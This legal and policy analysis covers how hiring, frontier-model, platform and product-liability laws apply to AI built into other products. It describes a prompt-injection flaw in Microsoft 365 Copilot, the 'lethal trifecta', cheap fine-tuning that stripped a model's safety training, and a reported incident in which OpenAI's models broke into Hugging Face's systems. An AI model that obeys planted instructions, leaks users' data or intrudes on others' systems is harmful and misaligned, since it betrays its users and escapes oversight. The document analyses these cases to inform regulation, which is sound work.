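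The city agency responsible, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, defined the quoted words narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgement. An employer can therefore stay outside the law by giving the score a little less weight, as in this invented example:

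| Criterion | Weight | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score | 30% | 90 | 40 |
| Work test | 35% | 70 | 75 |
| Recruiter's rating | 35% | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 100% | 76 | 64.5 |

Applicant B did better on the test and with the recruiter, but applicant A wins because their AI scores differ by 50 points and their other scores by only five, even though the AI score has the smallest weight. Applicant B could argue that the AI score overruled the other two criteria, and the employer would reply that it only combined all three. Applicant B would have to know the weights to make that argument, and the employer doesn't have to disclose them.

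The law also mentions spreadsheets and databases as examples of tools that normally fall outside it. That made sense in 2021, when the city council passed the law, but an employer can now ask an assistant inside a spreadsheet to rank a list of applicants. The exclusion shouldn't apply to that use, because it covers only tools that do not assist such decisions. However, an employer who sees the word "spreadsheet" might easily conclude otherwise.

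For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright, J. Nathan Matias and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. If only one employer in 20 used a covered tool, nearly all of those employers complied, but if half used one, more than 90% of those employers failed to publish an audit. Outsiders couldn't tell which was true, because an employer that decides its tool isn't covered publishes nothing, just like an employer that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

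The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above that. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a poor result also has a reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool, and Wright and colleagues suggest that this discretion may explain the pattern.

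An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, came closer to measuring violations. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Complaining was also difficult. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the right department.

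Employers therefore had little incentive to comply. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts separately, so an employer that broke the law on 250 working days could owe up to $374,000. If the city checked one employer in 1,000 each year and noticed one violation in 17, roughly the ratio of its count to the auditors', the expected penalty would be $374,000 ÷ 17,000, or about $22 a year, far less than a bias audit costs.

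The EU system should work better than New York City's in some respects. The software company classifies the tool for all its customers, so regulators have far fewer decisions to check than in New York City, where every employer makes its own. A CV-ranking tool is on the EU's list whatever weight an employer gives its scores. A provider that claims an exception must also write an assessment and register the tool, so a missing record would suggest noncompliance.

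The register, though, covers only systems whose purpose is on the list, whether they are high-risk or exempt. A mail company that excludes hiring in all its documents never needs an exception and never registers. It leaves no more trace than a New York employer that published nothing, even if thousands of its customers rank applicants with its assistant.

The Comptroller's method would work for both laws. Auditors took a small sample of companies, checked each one themselves and compared the results with what the regulator had found. An EU authority could do the same with 30 general-purpose assistants, sending each a set of invented job applications and comparing its responses with the exclusions in its documents. The tests would be cheap enough to repeat after major updates, and the authority could begin before the hiring duties take effect in December 2027.

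## Do obligations on the underlying model reach the products built on it?

If an employer ranks job applicants with a general mail assistant, the EU's register might have no record of it, but the law probably already covered the model behind the assistant when the mail company licensed it. The EU and three US states regulate the most powerful general-purpose models directly, whatever products contain them. These laws address dangers that come from the model itself, such as expert help in making a weapon. They do much less about dangers that arise when an integrator connects the model to a mailbox.

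### Triggers based on computing power and revenue

Developers train a model by adjusting its numerical parameters through an enormous number of arithmetic operations. The number of operations grows with the size of the model and the amount of training data. Developers can estimate it before they start because they have to reserve the computer chips. This makes it a convenient trigger for a law.

The EU AI Act has two tiers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because its task is too narrow. Above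 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger specific to the most advanced models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also document the model for the authorities and for integrators, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

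A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and meet the duties while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards to make this argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk. By contrast, the boiler maker in the previous section could probably avoid the high-risk duties by adding a separate safety valve.

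The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The American states set the threshold ten times higher. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must publish a report on each new model, including the model's intended uses, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and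 summarise its risk assessments.

New York first defined large developers by computing power, then adopted California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois uses nearly the same definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It also requires an annual independent audit of developers above the revenue threshold, starting in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

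In all three states, the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model. A software company with $50 billion in revenue that licenses another company's model has no obligations under these laws, even if it builds the model into every product it sells.

### Models inside their makers' own products

None of these triggers refers to the host product, so the arguments that helped Microsoft in 1998 and Electronic Arts in the Netherlands don't help here. Moving a model from a chatbot into a mail program doesn't change how many operations its training took. Adding a calendar and a task list to the program doesn't change that number either, whereas adding weight to a tool diluted the chemical in its grip. A developer also can't escape the revenue test by putting the model in a small subsidiary, because the states count affiliates' revenue.

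California's law applies when a developer makes a model available to others for use or for "combination with other software", which closely describes embedding. EU law goes further and covers a developer that never offers its model separately. If the developer builds the model into its own product and releases that product in the EU, the European Commission considers the model to be on the market too. Google would therefore have to meet the obligations on models for Gemini even if Gemini were available only as a feature of Gmail.

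If the mail company licenses a model from a developer in the EU market, the developer is the provider of the model and the mail company is the provider of the assistant. If the licence was granted abroad and the mail company then sells its program in the EU, the developer normally becomes the model's provider at that point. But if the developer had clearly ruled out distribution in the EU, the mail company becomes the model's provider instead.

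This stops undocumented models from entering the EU inside other products. It also means the mail company would have to publish a summary of training data it has probably never seen, so in practice it would need a different model for its European customers.

The EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026). Andrš quotes OpenAI's finding that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The European Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. A model that helps run Gmail's spam filter would qualify, but it is less clear whether a model used only for research would.

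Uuk reported in November that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, how these affected the EU, and what they have changed since. Nobody had embedded the research model in a host product, so a law that applied only to products would not have covered the incident.

### When an integrator becomes the model's provider

Integrators often fine-tune a licensed model, meaning they train it further on their own data. The AI Act does not say how much fine-tuning makes an integrator responsible for the model. The European Commission set a threshold in 2025, under which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

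Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. The mail company could use up to 2 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning without becoming the provider, far more than it would need to teach the model its house style. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. For any model above the systemic-risk threshold, this fallback is stricter than the limit based on the model's actual figure. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore leave its customers with a lower limit, so an integrator planning heavy fine-tuning should ask for them before signing.

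The Commission made the limit relative because the same extra training data takes more computing power on a larger model. It acknowledged that few modifications would currently exceed the limit. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the full duties for such models. California's definition seems even more generous, because it covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations.

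The computing power used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification matters for safety. In a 2023 study, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples for less than $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards by accident. An integrator could do either with far less than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Other changes that matter for safety, such as giving the assistant permission to send mail, involve no training.

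### One model in a mail program, a toy and a hiring tool

Suppose three companies license the same model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. In the EU, the model's developer has one set of systemic-risk duties, no matter how many products contain the model. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer has no such duties because the model is below those states' threshold.

| Product | What the integrator adds | A danger that results |
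|---|---|---|
| Mail program | Private mail, messages from strangers, permission to send | A stranger's message gets the assistant to forward a confidential file |
| Talking toy | A friendly voice, a very young user | The toy gives a small child advice that is safe only for an adult |
| Hiring tool | CVs, instructions for scoring them | The tool scores women lower than equally qualified men |

The developer could test whether the model helps people make weapons, and one good test would cover all three products. It could find some of the bias in the hiring tool by testing the model on invented CVs, though the result would depend on the scoring instructions, which the hiring company writes. It could not test the mail assistant's permissions, because they do not exist until the mail company sets them.

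The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists four risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The summary that left out the clinic patient's chest pain does not fit any of them. California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage, and that involves expert help with weapons, unsupervised criminal conduct or escape from human control. If poor summaries led to one death in each of 60 clinics, those would be 60 separate incidents, and none would meet the definition.

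Both definitions suit the laws' aims, since a legislature has good reason to keep a law about disasters short. But the hiring tool is also subject to duties under the AI Act because of its purpose, and toys have their own safety law. No such rules apply to the mail program, so apart from the general security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, its users rely mainly on the duties on the underlying model for protection.

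Obligations on the underlying model do not cover some flaws in the products built on it. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed one such flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's mail and files. A message from a stranger could lead the assistant to pass on private information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

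The underlying model could not have leaked anyone's mail from a chat window without mailbox access. That month, the programmer Simon Willison called the general pattern the "lethal trifecta", a combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. A mail assistant has all three almost by definition. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of leak, and the integrator is usually the only company that can do so.

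The AI Office supervises the model, but national authorities would usually supervise these products. A national authority would supervise even a toy made by the model's own developer, because the European Union made an exception for AI related to products under its product safety laws when it widened the AI Office's role in July 2026. A national inspector who wants the model's technical documents must ask the AI Office to request them.

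### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The economic case for duties on model developers comes from accident law. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, now usually called the least-cost avoider. That party will take a precaution if it is worth taking, and nobody else needs to spend money on a less effective one. For weapons risks, the least-cost avoider is clearly the developer. If a proper test costs 3 million and 1,000 companies building the model into products each have to run it, the total is 3 billion instead of 3 million.

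Forwarded files are a harder case. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hidden instructions in email would cause harm of 10 million a year to the mail program's users.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trains the model to ignore instructions in documents | 6 million | 60% |
| The mail company asks for confirmation before sending to a new address | 0.5 million | 90% |
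| Customers check everything the assistant sends | 8 million | 50% |

The mail company is the least-cost avoider here, and its confirmation step leaves harm of 1 million. If the developer also trained the model, it would prevent another 0.6 million of harm at a cost of 6 million, which would be wasteful for one product. But the training improves every product that contains the model, so it is worth its cost once there are more than ten, even though every integrator already asks for confirmation. With 50 products, it would prevent 30 million of harm for the same 6 million.

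The usual argument, which places the whole duty on one party, fails when each party's precautions add to the other's. The law would lose the integrators' easy confirmation step if it relied on the developer alone, and would lose the developer's training if it relied on integrators alone.

Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the principle in 1972 by asking which party is best placed to compare the costs and act on the comparison. This helps with the clinic, which could easily avoid missing the chest pain by having the receptionist open every message, but only if it knew how often the summaries left something out. The mail company is much better placed to measure that.

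Research on downstream developers, meaning companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify somebody else's model, also supports dividing duties. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), by Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, points out that these companies can add dangerous capabilities or weaken safeguards, which can defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. But they are numerous and varied, and regulating them all could be impractical and hold back innovation. Williams and colleagues expect the law will have to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They see a case for direct duties on downstream developers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

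This works for fine-tuning through a developer's own servers, where the developer can refuse a request. It works less well for models that anyone can download, and it doesn't cover most of the mail company's decisions, because permissions and confirmation steps don't modify the model.

### What each company must tell the next

The companies could settle this by contract, and a large integrator probably would. A small one has little bargaining power against a model developer, so the AI Act requires developers to share some information. They must give integrators documentation covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements for integration and the kinds of data used to develop it. The documentation must enable integrators to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and developers must keep it up to date. The European Commission treats later versions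 from the same developer as the same model, so these duties continue after release. This partly solves the problem of features that change after a single safety test.

The European Union rewrote Article 25 of the Act in July 2026 to add further duties for high-risk systems. If an employer becomes the provider by giving an assistant a high-risk purpose, the original provider must help it, including by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. If the mail company knows that its assistant tends to overlook qualifications near the end of a long CV, it would have to tell an employer that became the provider by using the assistant for hiring.

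Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, including the model, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model it downloaded for free would therefore apparently need an agreement with the model's publisher, which has little reason to sign one.

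The duty to help employers does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The mail company's exclusion of hiring keeps its assistant out of the high-risk category, and it could also release the company from helping the 9,000 employers that rank applicants anyway. Those employers would become providers without the documents, information about failure modes or access they need to meet a provider's obligations.

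The exception protects companies from supporting uses they tried to prevent, which is reasonable for access and testing but much harder to defend for known failure modes. The mail company already has a list of these failures, and publishing it would cost almost nothing. It would also help the clinic, which has no rights under Article 25 because sorting routine messages does not clearly count as high-risk.

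### Criticism of compute thresholds

The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds are short-sighted and likely to fail because the relationship between computing power and risk is uncertain and keeps changing.

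One reason is that training methods improve. If developers needed half as much computing power each year for the same result, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, and California's law would no longer cover it even though it was just as capable. Developers also keep building larger models, so more of them pass a fixed threshold that once covered only the most advanced. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months.

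In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the computing power. EU law partly covers this, because it treats a developer's further work on its own model as part of the same model. It is less clear how the law applies when a different company trains a new model on the large model's answers, since that company has not modified the large model.

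Models can also reason through a problem in many steps before they answer. An integrator can often make an assistant more capable by letting it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. The mail company could do this by changing one setting, long after the developer had finished its risk assessment.

The threshold can exempt a model that makes an integration more dangerous. The mail company might replace its large model with a small one that runs on the user's laptop and took 10^22 operations to train. None of these laws would normally impose duties on the small model. Yet it would have the same access to the mailbox, and it would probably leave more out of its summaries and be easier for a stranger to mislead.

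The main defence of compute thresholds is that they only have to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, argues that computing power is the best available first filter because it is related to capability, easy to quantify, and known early. Heim and Koessler also warn against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. The EU's threshold is fairly close to a first filter, since providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the line. California's threshold has no such procedure, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside it until the law changes.

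*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "imperfect but necessary tools". It advises governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value, and mentions a model's number of users as another possible measure. Counting users would capture how widely a model is embedded in other products, provided that the law defined who counts as a user.

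The EU has been slow to update its threshold. France and Germany pressed for a higher one in 2025 to spare local companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)), but had not committed to a change by April, and the July amendment of the Act left the threshold unchanged.

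California's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on the state's definitions by 1 January 2027. By law, it must prefer definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarised in November, also raised verification, objecting that the strictest duties rest on providers' own declarations and asking for the means to check claims about computing power.

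Either government could also sample models from above and below its computing-power threshold, including distilled models, and give them all the same tests of dangerous abilities, with extra time to reason. The results would help to show whether the threshold is in the wrong place or computing power is the wrong measure.

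## How far do open-ended duties reach embedded AI?

Open-ended duties, such as managing the risks of a service or selling a product as safe as people may expect, can cover a feature whose model falls below every compute threshold. Authorities have recently applied such duties to an image tool in a social network and to driver assistance in a car. A US agency proposed such a duty for the software that brokers and investment advisers use, but later dropped the proposal.

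### An image tool inside X

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It has its own app and is also built into X, Musk's social network, where users can mention the Grok account in a post and get a public reply. In late December 2025, Grok on X gained a picture-editing feature, and users were soon asking it to undress people, including children, in photographs.

The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images showing the sexual abuse of children at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from roughly 100 sexualised images of children in a sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone would allow a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, so 23,000 is better read as a central estimate than as a minimum.

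Building Grok into X increased the harm. According to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, the integration gave the image tool a much wider audience than the original chatbot had. The victim's photo, the request and the altered picture could also all appear in one public thread.

It also brought the tool under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their service and its related systems, including the spread of illegal content. This duty is open-ended, but a fixed threshold for the host platform's number of users determines whether it applies. Before adding a function that could critically change its risks, a platform must also assess that function and send the European Commission a report. On 26 January 2026, the Commission announced that it would examine whether X had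 met either duty for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The more closely Grok is integrated into X, the more clearly X is responsible for it, whereas Microsoft gained in 1998 by arguing that its browser was part of Windows. X can still dispute where its service ends. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and concluded that X should have assessed all three variants of Grok because each was either part of its service or a related system. One report considered child sexual abuse material and classed its spread as a "low risk item".

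X decided what its reports would cover, and the omission became important only after the harm. But the Commission had the reports and could see that X had added a chatbot, so it could have asked about the gap before December. A regulator in New York City has no similar document from an employer that decides its hiring tool is exempt.

### What the standalone app escaped

British law shows the effect of embedding most clearly, because it treats the Grok chatbot differently when it is built into X than when it is offered on its own. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three weeks later, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service.

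A chatbot is outside the Act altogether if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, if it does not search several websites or databases to answer, and if it cannot generate pornography. A chatbot that meets only some of these conditions may be covered for only some of what it produces.

| Where someone makes the image | Duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| With the Grok account on X, in a public post | X must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove it quickly |
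| With a standalone chatbot, privately and without a web search | None for the illegal image as such |
| The same, if the image is pornographic | The provider must use effective age checks |

The age checks protect children from seeing pornography but do not protect the person in the picture. In February Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over the age checks. The criminal law also protected victims from 6 February, when it became an offence to create such an image or ask for one, but that offence applies to the user.

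The DSA has a similar gap. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, note that the DSA can deal with an AI tool inside a covered platform but not with a separate "nudification" app, which digitally undresses people in photos. A standalone assistant can come under the strictest DSA duties if it is large enough. The Commission has designated ChatGPT for these duties, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, but a nudification app with 200,000 users is too small to qualify.

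Embedding AI in another product widened coverage only because of the kind of product. Putting the imaginary mail assistant in a mail program would not widen coverage. The British Act exempts services on which email is the only content users share, and the DSA's duties on systemic risk apply to search engines and to platforms that spread content to the public. These laws address illegal material passing between users, and a summary that leaves out a patient's chest pain is not illegal material.

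### Two cases without a decision

Neither case had produced a finding about Grok by early December 2026. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the British case to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, a problem unrelated to Grok. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside the child-protection duties without ruling on them. Ofcom aims to publish another update by the end of 2026. The largest possible fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

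The Commission's case is also open, and the DSA's record suggests a long wait. The first fine under the Act, €120 million, also went to X, partly over its blue checkmarks, and followed a two-year investigation. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul it, with the US Justice Department's support, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) concerns scam advertisements and the same open-ended duty to assess and reduce risks. That case began in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, 31 months later. At the same pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in August 2028. Two cases are too few for a reliable forecast, and the Grok case could well go faster because it concerns a single feature whose worst results nobody defends.

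X changed the feature much sooner than that. Ofcom contacted the company on 5 January, and by 15 January Ofcom reported that X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. By then public anger was intense and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so it is hard to say how much the legal duties contributed. They did give Ofcom the power to require information from X.

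The duty to report before launch could be the most useful part of the DSA for embedded AI, since it applies when a company is about to release an update. It is also the easiest to enforce, because whether X sent the Commission a report on Grok's new functions beforehand is a simple question of fact, while judging whether X's safeguards were adequate takes experts and lawyers. The Commission would still have to show that the functions were likely to have a critical impact on X's risks, which the events of January make easier. It could decide whether X breached the reporting duty first and leave the harder questions for later.

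### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The EU's legislators added a ban to the AI Act in the July 2026 amendment without waiting for the Commission to act. It has applied since 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stanciuc, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

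A company may not place a system on the market if its intended purpose is to produce such material, as with the nudification app. Nor may a company release a general tool if its design or features make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and its safeguards do not reliably prevent it. Users break the ban only if they use a system to produce such material.

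Suppose a company with a holiday photo app licenses an image model and adds a box where people can type the change they want. The company never mentions nudity, so a law based on stated purpose would not cover it, but the second test would, because somebody will certainly ask for nude images. The draft guidelines on high-risk systems would let the imaginary mail company avoid duties by excluding hiring in its documents, but a sentence in the photo app's terms of service would hardly "reliably prevent" people from making such images. The European Union lists measures that might, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. These must match the state of the art and demonstrably make such images less likely.

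The law gives no acceptable failure rate, and the share of forbidden requests a filter stops is a misleading measure because users can keep trying. Suppose the photo app's filter stops 99% of forbidden requests. A user who gets 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). With a filter that stops 99.9%, the chance is still about 10%. Suspending accounts after three blocked requests would cut it to 3%, even with the weaker filter. Regulators should therefore test what a persistent user can achieve, which also fits the word "reproducible" better than the success rate of a single request.

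The ban leaves out much of what happened on X because it applies only where intimate parts or sexual acts are visible. Seck and Maier pointed out during the negotiations that many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis, and the final text kept that limit. The law has to set a limit somewhere to exempt ordinary swimwear and clothing try-on tools, but the ban does not help a woman whose photo a stranger has altered to show her in a bikini. The DSA's open-ended duty may still cover such pictures, because it includes risks of gender-based violence.

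Small developers have to judge the state of the art without much help for now, because the Commission's guidelines on the EU ban on AI nudification tools are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reported that shortly before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce it.

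*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban took effect. That is too soon to judge the law, but these sites are the simplest legal cases because undressing people is their declared purpose, so the obstacle must be finding and stopping their operators. The Commission has started with companies it can reach, using the DSA on the first day to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how people find the apps through them. An embedded tool, by contrast, is harder to classify, but its maker is usually a company with a known address and a business to lose.

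### Software defects under the new EU directive

Fines go to governments, so people injured by a faulty AI feature need their own claim, and the EU has made that claim easier to bring. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The maker of a defective product owes compensation even if it was careful. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

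The 1985 law left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive covers software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It also covers components, including digital services that a product needs for one of its functions, so a model on an AI company's servers could be a component of the mail program. The mail company is liable for defects in the whole program. The model's developer is also liable if the model was defective and made the program defective, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the design of the mail program or in the mail company's instructions to the developer.

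Under the new directive, a maker normally escapes liability if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a software update under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A large enough change also counts as a new release. If the mail company adds an assistant in 2027 to a program first sold in 2019, and the assistant creates a danger that the old program did not have, the directive would probably apply.

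Suppose the clinic's patient with chest pain has a heart attack after the receptionist, relying on the summary, calls back too late. The patient first presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the email and the summary that left out the symptom. The court can then order the mail company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court will presume it. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

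The court would still have to decide whether omitting one urgent symptom in 50 makes a mail program defective. The test is the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given foreseeable uses and the maker's instructions. The mail company might also argue that the summary was only information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive also excludes mere information. The patient would reply that the fault was in the software that wrote the summary. That seems the better argument, but no court has decided it.

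The kinds of damage covered are a much tighter limit. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used professionally. If the assistant deletes a family's photographs, the family has a claim, but a clinic that loses its appointments to the same bug has none under the directive. Financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination is not enough on its own, which excludes most of what could go wrong with the forwarded file and the biased hiring tool. The Commission proposed a second directive to make other claims about AI easier to prove, but dropped it in 2025.

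### A dropped phone and Autopilot

American juries already decide such claims about features built into machines. The best-known recent case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerned Autopilot, which steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from traffic while the driver watches the road.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran past a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of the road and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

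Angulo and the Benavides family argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had oversold the system. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was meant for controlled-access highways, but the car did not enforce that limit. General Motors' competing system worked only on highways the company had mapped. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

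On 1 August 2025 the jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly. It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for both sets of plaintiffs | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% of the compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
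| Total Tesla owes | $242.6 million |

Tesla said it would appeal and argued that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs said the limit was three times the whole compensation, or $387 million, so it would not reduce the award. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

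The product was the car, so the jury could consider everything in it, and nobody had to decide whether Autopilot was a separate product or what its main purpose was. The limits stated in the manual did not protect Tesla, because part of the complaint was that the design let drivers ignore them. A disclaimer carries more weight under most bright-line triggers.

Under the new European directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. A European court that found the car defective would therefore hold Tesla liable for all the compensation and leave it to recover a share from McGee. This protects victims when the driver has no money. It also means that an integrator may have to pay first for a customer's carelessness, though it would not face American punitive damages.

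Proof was difficult even with a wrecked car. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find data the car had recorded around the crash, but a specialist they hired recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla said its mistake was not deliberate. With a mail assistant there is no wreck to examine, and the logs are usually on the company's servers. The directive's presumption of a defect when a company withholds evidence therefore matters more for software than for cars.

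The verdict came more than six years after the crash. Tesla had acted sooner, but still more than four years after Benavides died. In December 2023 it recalled about two million cars to add stronger driver alerts through a software update, after the federal road safety regulator concluded that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. Tesla had also won two jury trials in California in 2023 over crashes that drivers or their families blamed on Autopilot. The facts of the cases differed, and one verdict does not bind the next jury, so *Benavides* does not give companies a clear design requirement.

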